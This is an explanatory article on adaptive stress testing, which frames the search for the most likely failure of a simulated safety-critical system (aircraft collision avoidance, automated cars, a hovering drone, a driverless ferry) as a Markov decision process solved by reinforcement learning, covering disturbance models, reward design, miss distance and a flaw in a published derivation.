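# Adaptive stress testing: searching a simulator for likely failures as a Markov decision process

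## What problem does adaptive stress testing solve?

Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding the most likely way a system can fail in a simulator. A search algorithm chooses the random events that affect the system, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or the movements of other people, and looks for the most probable sequence that ends in a failure. Engineers use it on systems whose failures can kill people but happen too rarely for ordinary testing to show how they occur. Most published work concerns aircraft collision avoidance and automated driving.

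Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues presented the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, at the Digital Avionics Systems Conference in September 2015. They wanted to examine a prototype of ACAS X, software that the United States Federal Aviation Administration was developing to succeed TCAS, the aircraft collision avoidance system in service since 1993. Both systems track nearby aircraft and instruct the pilot to climb or descend when a collision threatens. *Adaptive Stress Testing*, by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), generalized the method. The journal version, with the same title, appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in December 2020.

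### The parts of a test

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes an automated car approaching a pedestrian crossing, an example that is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The car starts 35 m from the crossing at 11.20 m/s, about 40 km/h. One pedestrian starts 2 m away and walks across the road at 1 m/s. Without braking, the car would reach the crossing after 3.1 seconds.

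The *system under test* is the driving software. The first study of this scenario, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019), used a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule for following the vehicle ahead at a safe distance. The modified version treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead, so the car stops at the crossing when someone is on it. The car ignores anyone still on the kerb. Koren and colleagues knew this was unsafe, but they were trying out a search method rather than building a good driver.

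Everything else that matters to the outcome belongs to the *environment*, here the road, the pedestrian and the errors in the car's sensors. The *simulator* is the program that contains both the system and the environment and advances them in discrete time steps. At each step, the sensors measure the pedestrian's position and velocity with some error, a filter smooths the measurements, the driving software sets the car's acceleration, and the simulator moves the car and the pedestrian. The *state* s is the full description of the simulated world at one moment, including any memory the software keeps.

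A *disturbance* x is a random quantity in the environment that the search can choose at each time step. At the crossing, it consists of six numbers per pedestrian: two components of the pedestrian's acceleration, two sensor errors in the measured velocity and two in the measured position. A *disturbance model* p(x | s) gives the probability of disturbance x in state s, or the probability density if x is continuous. Testers build it from expert knowledge or fit it to data. Koren and colleagues used a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on zero, so that on average a pedestrian keeps the same speed and direction and the sensor readings are correct. They acknowledge that a real pedestrian's behaviour could also depend on the car's position and the pedestrian's attentiveness.

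The *failure event* E is the set of states the tester wants to reach, here all states in which the car and a pedestrian collide. A *path* is the sequence of states and disturbances in one run. Runs at the crossing took up to 100 time steps, so the search has to choose up to 600 numbers with one pedestrian and up to 1,200 with two.

Adaptive stress testing treats the system being tested, such as driving software, as a *black box*. It feeds the system inputs and observes the system's behavior, without needing to see inside. There was little alternative for ACAS X, because the Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototype as a compiled program that did not expose its internal state.

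### Why it matters how likely a failure is

A search with that much freedom can nearly always produce a crash. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment, causing an unavoidable collision. At the crossing, the pedestrian can run into the side of a passing car. The risk in the air never reaches zero either, because surveillance is noisy, pilots take seconds to respond, and a system that warned of every conceivable manoeuvre would warn far too often. Showing that a system can fail therefore doesn't distinguish a good system from a poor one, and a tester who checks only for that will collect freak accidents.

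The disturbance model lets us rank failures by likelihood. A collision that depends on a pedestrian suddenly moving like a sprinter has a very low likelihood, much lower than one in which the pedestrian keeps walking and the car reacts too late. The second collision is also the one an engineer can do something about. Koren and colleagues give two reasons for wanting the *most likely failure path*, the path with the highest likelihood among those that end in E. It reveals a way of failing that designers can then address, and its likelihood is an upper bound on the likelihood of any other failure path.

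That ceiling applies to each path separately, not to the total probability of failure. A thousand distinct failure paths with a probability of one in ten million each add up to one in ten thousand. The ceiling also holds only if the search has found the true maximum, and Koren and colleagues warn that the method can settle on a local maximum instead. They add that it needs accurate models of every actor in the scenario. With a poor disturbance model, the search will rank failures by probabilities that don't match the real world.

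Likelihood is also an imperfect guide to usefulness, because it measures how ordinary the disturbances are and ignores who is at fault. In two of the three crossing scenarios that Koren and colleagues tried, the pedestrian was at fault in the collisions, and the results didn't show how to improve the car. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports the same tendency towards unavoidable failures, including a pedestrian who causes a collision with a stopped car. The search worked as specified in these cases, since the tester had defined failure as any collision, and a person walking into a car is not especially improbable under a simple disturbance model. Likelihood filters out contrived failures, but to exclude these collisions as well, both groups propose restricting the failure event E to collisions for which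 the car is responsible. This requires a formal definition of responsibility, which Corso and colleagues took from an existing set of mathematical driving rules.

### What it costs to wait for a failure

The simplest way to look for failures is *direct Monte Carlo simulation*. The tester runs the simulator many times, draws every disturbance at random from the disturbance model, and keeps the runs that end in the failure event. No search guides the draws, so on average the fraction of runs that fail equals the probability of failure under the model.

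For a mature system that is seldom. The standard failure event in collision avoidance is the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Lee and colleagues reproduce official figures for one version of ACAS X over 5,956,128 simulated encounters, generated by a statistical model of the national airspace that its makers had fitted to radar data. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.744 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter. On average, then, one failure takes

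$$\frac{1}{1.744 \times 10^{-4}} \approx 5{,}700 \text{ runs.}$$

Even if a system fails once in 5,700 runs on average, there is a 37% chance that 5,700 runs contain no failure, and a tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one needs about 17,200. The number of runs needed grows as the system improves. On the same encounters, the older TCAS had a failure probability of 2.179 × 10⁻⁴, or one failure in about 4,600 runs. The number also depends heavily on the choice of encounters. On another set of 100,000, the same version of ACAS X had a near collision about once in 53 runs.

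A few thousand runs are manageable with a fast simulator, but they yield a single example of failure, picked by chance, which may be far from the most likely one. Lee and colleagues observed in 2015 that simulating 1.5 million encounters gave insight into the relative safety of TCAS and ACAS X, but that a meaningful set of failure examples would take an extremely large number of simulations. The average failure probability of 1.744 × 10⁻⁴ also combines encounters of very different danger. For two particular aircraft with fixed starting positions, the probability may be far lower, or failure may be impossible. Lee and colleagues ran direct simulation on 100 such fixed encounters under a time limit and found no near mid-air collisions.

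### Three tasks

Whether those costs matter depends on what the tester is after. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks. *Falsification* is the search for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail; one counterexample completes it, however strange. *Most-likely failure analysis* is the search for the failure with the highest likelihood under the disturbance model. *Failure probability estimation* produces a number instead of an example, namely the share of all runs, weighted by their probability, that end in failure:

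$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{\text{the run ends in } E\}\right],$$

where the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 for a run that fails and 0 for a run that does not, and the expectation 𝔼 averages over the disturbance model. The figure of 1.744 × 10⁻⁴ is an estimate of this kind. An authority deciding whether to accept a system needs such a number, while an engineer who wants to repair the system gets more from an example.

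Adaptive stress testing is a method for most-likely failure analysis. When it succeeds, it also produces a counterexample, as falsification does, but the two have different aims. Lee and colleagues point out that existing falsification algorithms look for the run with the lowest *robustness*, a score that falls as a run comes closer to breaking the safety requirement and keeps falling the more badly the run breaks it. Adaptive stress testing compares paths that reach E only by their likelihood, so it doesn't matter whether a collision is grazing or violent. The method also does not estimate P_fail. For that purpose, the Stanford AI Lab's overview of the field recommends importance sampling, a family of techniques that draw failures more often than the disturbance model would and use the results to estimate the true probability. *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues,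 teaches falsification and failure probability estimation to advanced undergraduates and graduate students.

*Formal verification* tries to prove that no failure exists. It uses a mathematical model of the system and either covers every possible behaviour or derives safety as a theorem. It gives much stronger guarantees than sampling can, but it cannot handle large systems. Researchers who applied probabilistic model checking, a formal verification technique, to ACAS X had to use a simplified version of the system. Adaptive stress testing cannot prove that no failure exists, but it runs the actual software.

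### The objective

In words, the method looks for the sequence of disturbances with the highest likelihood, subject to the condition that the run ends in the failure event. Lee and colleagues write this as a constrained maximisation:

$$\max_{x_0, \dots, x_{t_{\text{end}}-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{t_{\text{end}}-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{t_{\text{end}}} \in E$$

Here x_t is the disturbance at time step t, s_t is the state at that step, and t_end is the step at which the run stops, either at a failure or when time runs out. The likelihoods multiply because disturbances at different time steps are modeled as independent. In 2015 Lee and colleagues stated the objective using the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, P(s_{t+1} | s_t), whereas the later version uses the disturbances directly.

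The product of the step densities can be larger for a path with many small disturbances than for a path with one large one. Suppose that the only disturbance is the pedestrian's sideways acceleration, which follows a bell curve around zero. A value k standard deviations from zero then has a density e^(−k²/2) times the peak. Take two collision paths of equal length, with the acceleration at zero in every step not mentioned here. On one, the pedestrian swerves by four standard deviations in a single step, which multiplies the path's likelihood by e⁻⁸, or about 1/3,000. On the other, the pedestrian drifts by one standard deviation in each of ten steps, which multiplies it by e⁻⁵, or about 1/150. The drifting path is about 20 times as likely, so the search should rank it higher.

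The objective is hard to solve. Even if each step offered only ten possible disturbances, a 50-step run would have 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, and real disturbances vary continuously. The effect of a disturbance also depends on what the system does next. For example, a pedestrian's step towards the road matters only if the car fails to brake.

### Decision processes and reinforcement learning

A *Markov decision process* is a standard mathematical form for problems in which early choices shape later ones. It describes an *agent*, whatever makes the choices, acting step by step in a world partly governed by chance. It has five parts. S is the set of possible *states*. A is the set of *actions* the agent can take. The *transition* function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The *reward* function R(s, a) gives a number for taking action a in state s.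 The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If the process ends after finitely many steps, γ can be set to 1 so that all rewards count equally.

A robot vacuum cleaner is a convenient example. The state is its position together with its battery charge, the actions are to clean, to move or to return to the charger, and the reward might be one point for each clean patch of floor and a large penalty for a flat battery. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot came to be there. A *policy* π is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The *return* G is the sum of the rewards along one path,

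$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{t_{\text{end}}} r_t \qquad (\gamma = 1),$$

and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. The robot may do best to give up a few points now and recharge, because a flat battery would cost it more later.

When the transition probabilities are available as formulas, a computer can calculate a good policy directly from them. Similarly, the designers of ACAS X modelled an encounter as a decision process in which the agent observes only part of the state, and used dynamic programming to compute the advisories. A black-box simulator doesn't provide such formulas, so a program can only try actions and observe what happens.

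*Reinforcement learning* is the family of methods for that situation. The algorithm takes actions, records the resulting rewards and states, and uses this record to choose better actions on later attempts. Many of these algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. If the estimates are accurate, the best policy is to take the action with the highest Q in each state.

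Reinforcement learning suits the search for failures because it can build on runs that nearly fail. Direct Monte Carlo simulation starts each run afresh. If one run brings the pedestrian to the kerb at an awkward moment and the car just manages to stop, the next run makes no use of that result. A reinforcement learning algorithm can return to the same opening and vary what comes after. In adaptive stress testing, the agent is the search algorithm, not the driving software. Its actions determine the disturbances, and its reward favours likely disturbances and reaching the failure event.

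## How does the choice of disturbances become a Markov decision process?

A reinforcement learning algorithm can search for failures only after someone has specified its states, actions, transitions and rewards. The easiest case is a simulator that exposes its whole state at every step. Lee and colleagues divide such a simulator into the system under test 𝓜 and the environment 𝓔, and describe a time step with one equation for each:

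$$\mu_{t+1},\; a_t = \mathcal{M}(\mu_t, o_t)$$

$$z_{t+1},\; o_{t+1} = \mathcal{E}(z_t, a_t, x_t)$$

The system has an internal state μ_t, such as the estimates that driving software keeps from earlier measurements. It receives an observation o_t, updates its internal state to μ_{t+1} and takes an action a_t, for example braking. The environment has its own state z_t, which at the pedestrian crossing includes the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian. The system's action a_t and the disturbance x_t together move the environment to z_{t+1} and produce the next observation o_{t+1}. (The curly 𝓔 is the environment; the plain E is still the failure event.)

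The simulator state is the pair s_t = [μ_t, z_t]. At each step the agent reads s_t and picks its action, x_t, and the simulator then applies both equations. The letter a stands for the agent's action in the general definition of a Markov decision process, but in these equations it stands for the action of the system under test.

For the Markov assumption to hold, s_t must contain everything that influences the next step, including the latest observation, o_t, which is easy to overlook. If the disturbances include sensor errors, o_t contains an error that the agent chose one step earlier and the system has not yet acted on, so z_t must store o_t.

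Lee's equations also include a delay, because the system chooses a_t from an observation made before x_t takes effect. In the 2020 formulation by Koren and colleagues, the disturbance is applied first and the system then acts within the same step. Either order gives a valid decision process, but the delay can matter when steps are long. With half-second steps, a car at 11.2 m/s travels another 5.6 m before its software can respond.

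### A drone in gusts

Koren and colleagues' simplest example is the cartpole, a standard exercise in which a controller pushes a cart sideways to keep a pole balanced on it. The state is the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular velocity, all zero at the start. The disturbance is an extra horizontal force at each step, and the system fails if the pole tilts too far or the cart strays too far.

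A smaller example, the author's own illustration, has only one number to follow. A drone tries to hover above a line on the ground, and y is its offset from the line in metres. In each step the controller cancels half of the offset and a gust x pushes the drone sideways:

$$y' = 0.5\,y + x$$

In the notation above, the controller has no memory, so μ is empty. It observes o = y and takes the action a = −0.5y, and the environment adds the action and the gust to the old offset. The gust follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever the offset:

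$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-x^2/2}$$

| Part of the decision process | Gust example |
|---|---|
| State | (t, y): the number of steps taken and the offset |
| Action | the gust x, any real number |
| Transition | from (t, y) to (t + 1, 0.5y + x), with certainty |
| Start | (0, 0) |
| Termination | failure if y ≥ 3 or y ≤ −3; otherwise the run stops at t = 3 |

Gusts of 1, 1.5 and 2 take the drone to offsets of 1, 2 and 3, so it fails at the last step. Three gusts of 1 take it to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and the run ends without a failure. If the first gust is 3, the run ends after one step.

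The state includes the step count because the offset alone does not determine which gusts are useful. If the drone is above the line (y = 0) with one step left, only a gust of at least 3 in either direction can cause a failure. With two steps left at the same offset, gusts of 1.2 and 2.4 are enough.

### How the probabilities move into the reward

An ordinary simulation draws the gust at random, so the transition from one state to the next is random. From an offset of 1, for example, the next offset follows a bell curve around 0.5. The gust is the only source of randomness, so the transition becomes deterministic when the agent chooses the gust. From an offset of 1, a gust of 1.5 always leads to an offset of 2.

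If f stands for the two simulator equations combined, so that s_{t+1} = f(s_t, x_t), the transition function of the decision process is

$$P(s' \mid s, x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s' = f(s, x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Corso and colleagues use the same f in their survey. They assume that the system and the environment are fixed, so only disturbances can affect what happens.

On its own, this step would spoil the search, because the agent could choose a gust of 10 as easily as a gust of 1. The reward therefore depends on how likely each disturbance is under the disturbance model. For each disturbance that doesn't end the run, the agent receives log p(x_t | s_t), which is −2.04 for a gust of 1.5 and −5.42 for a gust of 3. Direct Monte Carlo simulation rarely draws a gust of 3, whereas the agent can choose one at any step but receives a lower reward for it.

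The agent may also use randomness that is separate from the disturbance model. In one version of the crossing experiment, Koren and colleagues trained a neural network that outputs a bell curve at each step, from which their program drew the disturbance. This curve is the agent's policy and changes during training, while the disturbance model p stays fixed and only scores the disturbance drawn. A well-trained network may regularly propose movements that are rare under p if they lead to collisions.

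Because the transitions are deterministic and every run starts in the same state, an optimal policy can be written as a single list of disturbances. The objective can therefore be a maximum over sequences x_0, x_1, and so on, and an engineer can replay a failure exactly by feeding the same list back into the simulator.

### When some randomness stays outside the search

That argument fails if the simulator contains random quantities that the agent does not choose. Suppose that the drone's position sensor has an error w, also standard normal, and that the agent still picks only the gusts. The controller now cancels half of the *measured* offset, so

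$$y' = 0.5\,y + x - 0.5\,w.$$

Gusts of 1, 1.5 and 2 now cause a failure in only about half of the runs. The problem is still a Markov decision process, but its transitions are uncertain, and its solution is no longer the most likely failure path.

*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) states that reinforcement learning maximises the *expected* return. If transitions are deterministic, each disturbance sequence has only one outcome, so taking the expectation makes no difference. If transitions are uncertain, it can change which sequence the agent prefers. Suppose one disturbance sequence has probability 0.10 and causes a failure in one run out of five, depending on sensor errors, while a rarer sequence has probability 0.01 and always causes a failure. The first route to failure then has probability 0.02 and the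 second 0.01. But four out of five runs of the first sequence end without a failure and receive a heavy penalty, so an agent that maximises expected return prefers the second.

An algorithm that keeps only the highest-scoring run it has found has a different problem. It may keep a run that failed only because of a very unlikely sensor error, since the agent didn't choose that error and the score therefore includes no penalty for it.

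The cleanest remedy is to make w part of the disturbance. In the crossing experiments, for example, the sensor errors were among the numbers the agent chose. If a simulator has too many random quantities to control one by one, the agent can choose random seeds instead. A tester can also fix the leftover randomness by using the same random numbers in every run. That makes the transitions deterministic again, but the result holds only for that sequence of errors.

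### What the simulator has to provide

The search needs very little access to the simulator. Koren and colleagues list three functions:

- **Initialize** puts the simulator into its starting state.
- **Step** takes a disturbance and advances the simulation by one time step. It returns the probability of that transition and a flag that says whether the new state is in the failure event.
- **IsTerminal** returns true if the run has reached the failure event or the time limit.

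In the gust example, Initialize sets the offset to 0. Calling Step with a gust of 1 returns a density of 0.242 and no failure, and IsTerminal returns false, so the agent continues. Calling Step with 1.5 returns 0.130 and again no failure. Calling Step with 2 returns 0.054 and a failure, and IsTerminal ends the run. The agent updates its estimates and calls Initialize again. A simulator with a visible state also returns the new offset after each step.

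This interface is close to the one that reinforcement learning software uses. The *Usage* page of the AST Toolbox, a Python package, describes how the package wraps a tester's simulator as a "gym environment", a common format for such software. The tester supplies the sets of states and actions, the reward function and the code that controls the simulator. Existing learning algorithms can then run on the wrapped simulator.

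An agent that picks x directly can compute the likelihood p(x | s) itself, rather than get it from the simulator, if it has the disturbance model and whatever part of the state that model depends on. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023), the interface consists only of resetting and stepping, and a step returns only the failure flag. In the Julia package *POMDPStressTesting.jl*, Moss (2021) assigns the likelihood to the environment and the failure flag to the system under test.

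According to documentation from the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory, a tester can treat the system under test as a black box and only has to be able to initialise it, run it and read its output. The search needs a simulator that can return to the same start, a likelihood for each step and a flag for failure. A measure of the distance to failure helps, but AdaStress, NASA's package for the method, lists it only as preferable.

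These requirements can still exclude software that carries data over from one run to the next or reads the computer's clock. Such software may behave differently after each reset, and then the agent's earlier results no longer apply.

The failure flag must be defined as carefully here as in the crossing example, where many collisions were the pedestrian's fault. In *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel tested the collision avoidance of milliAmpere 2, a driverless passenger ferry that ran a public trial in Trondheim in 2022. At first, most of the failures they found were other vessels ramming the stationary ferry, so they changed the flag to count a collision only if the ferry was moving.

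### How visible is a visible state?

It is hard to treat the system as a black box while assuming that the simulator state is visible, because the state s includes μ, the system's internal memory. To see the full state, the tester must be able to read that memory, though it need not understand the code that uses it. A compiled program may not let the tester read its memory. AdaStress, like Vatle and colleagues, therefore applies the terms "black box" and "gray box" to the whole simulation. A gray-box simulation lets the agent set the random variables directly, while a black-box simulation accepts only a seed.

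Even a gray-box simulator often exposes less of its state than the equations require. The state that Vatle and colleagues pass to the agent contains the position and heading of each vessel, but not their speeds or the ferry's current plan. The agent acts once per second, whereas the ferry's planner updates its information about other vessels every four seconds. Two moments with identical positions and headings can therefore lead to different manoeuvres.

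The search still found collisions when the agent saw no state and chose only seeds. Vatle and colleagues recorded 4,035 failures in 50,000 runs of this version, or 8.1%, compared with 4,493, or about 9%, in 50,000 runs with the visible state. These counts don't measure how likely the failures were, and the comparison can't isolate the value of seeing the state, because the versions also differ in how the agent controls the disturbances.

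A Markov decision process is the wrong model for an agent that acts on what it currently sees if too much of the simulator's state is hidden. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, connect separately built ship models that exchange only inputs and outputs, so the same observation can correspond to several hidden states. They therefore use a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent chooses based on the history of observations and actions.

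### What the formulation assumes

Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent over time, given the state. Once the state is known, earlier disturbances tell us nothing more about the next one:

$$p(x_t \mid s_t, x_0, \dots, x_{t-1}) = p(x_t \mid s_t)$$

Real disturbances often persist. A gust can last several seconds, and a sensor that reads too high now will probably read too high a moment later. Suppose sensor errors have standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next, and three errors of +2 occur in a row. If the model treats errors as independent, the density of this sequence is e⁻⁶, or about 1/400, times the density of three zero errors. If the model includes the correlation, the ratio is about 1/9. The independent model therefore underestimates the relative density of the persistent error by a factor of about 44, and a search that uses it would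 wrongly pass over failures that depend on such errors.

The usual repair is to enlarge the state. If ε_t is the current error, the simulator can store it and compute the next one as

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = 0.9\,\varepsilon_t + x_t,$$

where the agent chooses only the fresh part x_t. The errors are then correlated while the disturbances remain independent. Vatle and colleagues use noise of this type, called a Gauss–Markov process, for the ferry's estimates of where other vessels are.

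Changing what the agent chooses can make the behaviour of people and vehicles more realistic. Sitorus and colleagues note that when an agent sets a ship's accelerations at short fixed intervals, the ship may follow abrupt, unrealistic paths. Their agent instead picks a *waypoint*, an intermediate destination, and picks the next one only once the ship is close to the current one. This keeps the ship's course between waypoints coherent without a separate model of how each acceleration depends on the last.

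The method also assumes a *finite horizon*, meaning that every run stops after a maximum number of steps, so a failure that takes longer to develop can't appear in the results. Koren and colleagues tried limits of 50, 75 and 100 steps at the crossing and found that only 100 covered the whole scenario. A longer horizon requires more simulation and gives the search more disturbances to choose.

Lee and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 1, so that the sum of the log-likelihoods is the logarithm of the path's likelihood. With a smaller γ, this equality no longer holds. Koren and colleagues used γ = 0.99 for their neural network at the crossing, which gives the last of 100 steps a weight of only 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37. A disturbance of three standard deviations lowers the log-likelihood by 4.5 compared with no disturbance, but in the last step it lowers the discounted return by only about 1.7. Discounting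 therefore favours paths in which the unlikely events come late. Koren and colleagues still judged the finished collisions by their likelihood, so the discount influenced the search but not the final comparison. In the 2021 study, they used γ = 1.

Each search begins from a fixed initial state and finds the most likely failure from that state. The path likelihood does not include the probability of the initial state, so to compare failures from two starts, a tester would have to multiply each likelihood by the probability of its start. The start can also change the kind of failure. At the crossing, Koren and colleagues moved the pedestrian from 2 m to 4 m away and found different collision paths.

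*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) makes the initial state an input to the Initialize function, so a tester can run the search again from another start. Some algorithms need to change the starting state within a single search. The 2021 study used the *backward algorithm*, which takes a failure found in a simplified simulator that takes less compute and trains on a detailed one, beginning ten steps before the end of that failure. Whenever a batch of runs produces a failure, the algorithm moves the starting point four steps earlier. The simulator must therefore be able to resume from states in the middle of a run, which is a stronger requirement than the reset the basic method relies on.

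## Which reward makes the search look for likely failures?

The agent has to reach the failure event, and it has to get there by likely disturbances. In their 2020 article, Lee and colleagues use this reward:

$$R(s, x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run has ended and } s \in E \\ -d & \text{if the run has ended and } s \notin E \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The *failure bonus* R_E is a nonnegative constant. The tester defines the *miss distance* d, a nonnegative number that measures how close a run without a failure came to one. While the run continues, the agent receives the log-likelihood of each disturbance it chooses as its reward.

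The reward also includes the log-likelihood of the last disturbance, because the agent chooses that disturbance before the run has ended. R_E or −d is added to this log-likelihood. If a program replaces the last log-likelihood with R_E, the reward no longer depends on how likely the last disturbance is. For the drone in gusts, a first gust of 30 would then score as well as a first gust of 3.

If ℓ stands for the sum of the log-likelihoods along a path, the return of a whole run is

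$$G = \begin{cases} \ell + R_E & \text{if the run fails} \\ \ell - d & \text{if it does not,} \end{cases} \qquad \ell = \sum_{t=0}^{t_{\text{end}}-1} \log p(x_t \mid s_t).$$

### From a product to a sum

The likelihood of a path is a product, but reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, because log(ab) = log a + log b. The logarithm is an increasing function, so a path with a larger product always has a larger sum of logarithms.

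In the gust example, the drone fails at an offset of 3 m. The densities of gusts of 1, 1.5 and 2 have a product of 0.0017, and their logarithms add up to −6.38. A single gust of 3 has a density of 0.0044 and a logarithm of −5.42. The single gust ranks higher on both scales, partly because a shorter path multiplies fewer densities. This effect of path length comes from how likelihood is defined, not from the reward.

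Logarithms also keep the numbers manageable. One of the near mid-air collisions that Lee and colleagues found has a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, or a log-likelihood of about −40.

Three published versions of the reward share this treatment of likelihood but differ in how they end a run:

| Version | Run ends in a failure | Run ends without one | Every other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2015 | 0 | −∞ | $\log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t)$ |
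| Lee and colleagues, 2020 | $R_E$ | $-d$ | $\log p(x \mid s)$ |
| Koren and colleagues, 2020 | 0 | $-\alpha - \beta f(s)$ | $-g(a) - \eta h(s)$ |

In the last row, α is a large penalty and g(a) depends on how likely the agent's action a is. The functions f and h are optional hints with weights β and η.

### Why an infinite penalty gives no guidance

The 2015 reward matches the original problem exactly. A failing path has a return equal to its log-likelihood, and every other path has a return of −∞. If any failure is possible, the path with the highest return is therefore the most likely failure path. The reward has no constants for the tester to choose.

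However, until the search finds its first failure, every run scores −∞. A drone that reaches 2.9 m scores the same as one that never moves. The agent can't tell which early disturbances are more promising, so it keeps drawing them at random. Lee and colleagues recognised in 2015 that their algorithm would then mostly do Monte Carlo sampling. For a system that fails once in thousands of runs, the search would typically need thousands of runs before it learned anything.

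In an algorithm that averages returns, a single −∞ also keeps the average at −∞, even if the next run from the same opening fails. A computer that updates the average step by step soon has to subtract −∞ from −∞, which is undefined.

In the first pedestrian-crossing study, Koren and colleagues therefore used a very large negative number instead. That fixes the arithmetic problem, but a constant penalty alone still doesn't guide the search toward failures. Suppose every drone run without a failure receives a penalty of 1,000. Those runs then differ only in log-likelihood, which is highest when there is no wind. Until the search finds a failure, the best return it can get is −1,002.76, for three gusts of zero, so the reward steers it away from failures.

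Lee and colleagues (2020) nevertheless suggest a constant as a fallback for testers who have no miss distance. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) deliberately removes the miss distance, here the distance between car and pedestrian, from the reward by setting β to 0 in the medium and hard versions of the crossing scenario. The guidance then has to come from the search algorithm itself.

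### What the miss distance adds

In their 2015 experiments, Lee and colleagues replaced −∞ with a penalty equal to the distance between the aircraft at their closest point, applied to each encounter without a near collision. For the crossing, Koren and colleagues used −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance between car and pedestrian at the end of the run). They report that this penalty steers early trials towards ending with the pedestrian closer to the car and makes the search converge faster.

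For the drone, let d be 3 minus the largest offset it reaches, in metres. The table shows six runs with R_E = 0. Its last column gives the return if the tester multiplies the miss distance by ten.

| Gusts | Largest offset (m) | Log-likelihood ℓ | Return with d | Return with 10d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −2.76 | −5.76 | −32.76 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 1.31 | −3.41 | −5.10 | −20.29 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.75 | −4.26 | −5.51 | −16.76 |
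| 1, 1.5, 1.9 | 2.90 | −6.19 | −6.29 | −7.19 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 3 (failure) | −6.38 | −6.38 | −6.38 |
| 3 | 3 (failure) | −5.42 | −5.42 | −5.42 |

With the plain miss distance, a drone that comes within 10 cm of failing scores worse than one in still air. Once the drone is about 1.3 m out, stronger gusts reduce the log-likelihood by more than the smaller miss distance adds to the reward, so the return stops rising. With ten times the weight on miss distance, the return keeps rising until the drone fails.

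In the aircraft experiments, the miss distance appears to have been weighted heavily enough. The best paths in the 2015 performance comparison had average returns of roughly −2,200 to −1,400, while the log-likelihoods of the published two-aircraft failures are around −40, so most of the score must have come from the distance, which was probably measured in feet, as in the plots.

The tester must also decide *when* to measure the distance. Lee and colleagues use the closest approach during the whole run, whereas Koren and colleagues use the distance at the end. Suppose a first gust of 2.9 is followed by still air. The drone's offset goes from 2.9 m to 1.45 m and then to 0.73 m. The closest approach gives a miss distance of 0.1 m, but the distance at the end is 2.27 m, so a reward based on the final distance doesn't reflect the near miss. Using the closest approach requires a small addition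 to the simulator state, which has to store the closest approach so far. Otherwise, the final reward will depend on something the state doesn't contain.

A plain distance may also be a poor measure of how close a run came to the failure event. Lee and colleagues favour the distance of closest approach because it shrinks as a run nears a collision and is smallest at one, but that isn't quite true of a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Two aircraft 490 feet apart at the same altitude have failed, even though they are farther apart than two aircraft with one 110 feet directly above the other, which have not. If two encounters each miss the failure event by 10 feet, one with the aircraft 110 feet apart vertically and the other with them 510 feet apart horizontally, the penalties are 110 and 510. The reward therefore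 steers the search towards vertical near misses for no good reason.

*Robustness*, the score that falsification algorithms minimise, avoids this. In their survey, Corso and colleagues write the safety requirement for this event in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time. If d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical separations, the standard rules for robustness turn the requirement into

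$$\rho = \min_t \, \max\left(d_h(t) - 500,\; d_v(t) - 100\right).$$

Both encounters now score 10. Robustness needs care too, because variables with large values can dominate it. Corso and colleagues mention normalising the variables, but the tester may not know their ranges in advance. A tester who uses robustness as a miss distance must also ignore its value once a run has failed, or the reward will steer the search towards violent failures rather than likely ones.

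### Does the highest return belong to the most likely failure?

Lee and colleagues argue that maximising the return also solves the original problem of finding the most likely failure path. Their derivation correctly writes the return as

$$\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t) + R_E \cdot \mathbb{1}\{\text{failure}\} - d \cdot \mathbb{1}\{\text{no failure}\}.$$

The last line replaces the sum of logarithms with the product of the densities and leaves the other two terms unchanged. The stated justification is that the logarithm is convex. It is concave, and neither property would justify the step. A sum of logarithms can be exchanged for a product because the logarithm is increasing, but only when the sum is the whole expression. Here it is one of three terms, so replacing it changes its weight relative to the other two.

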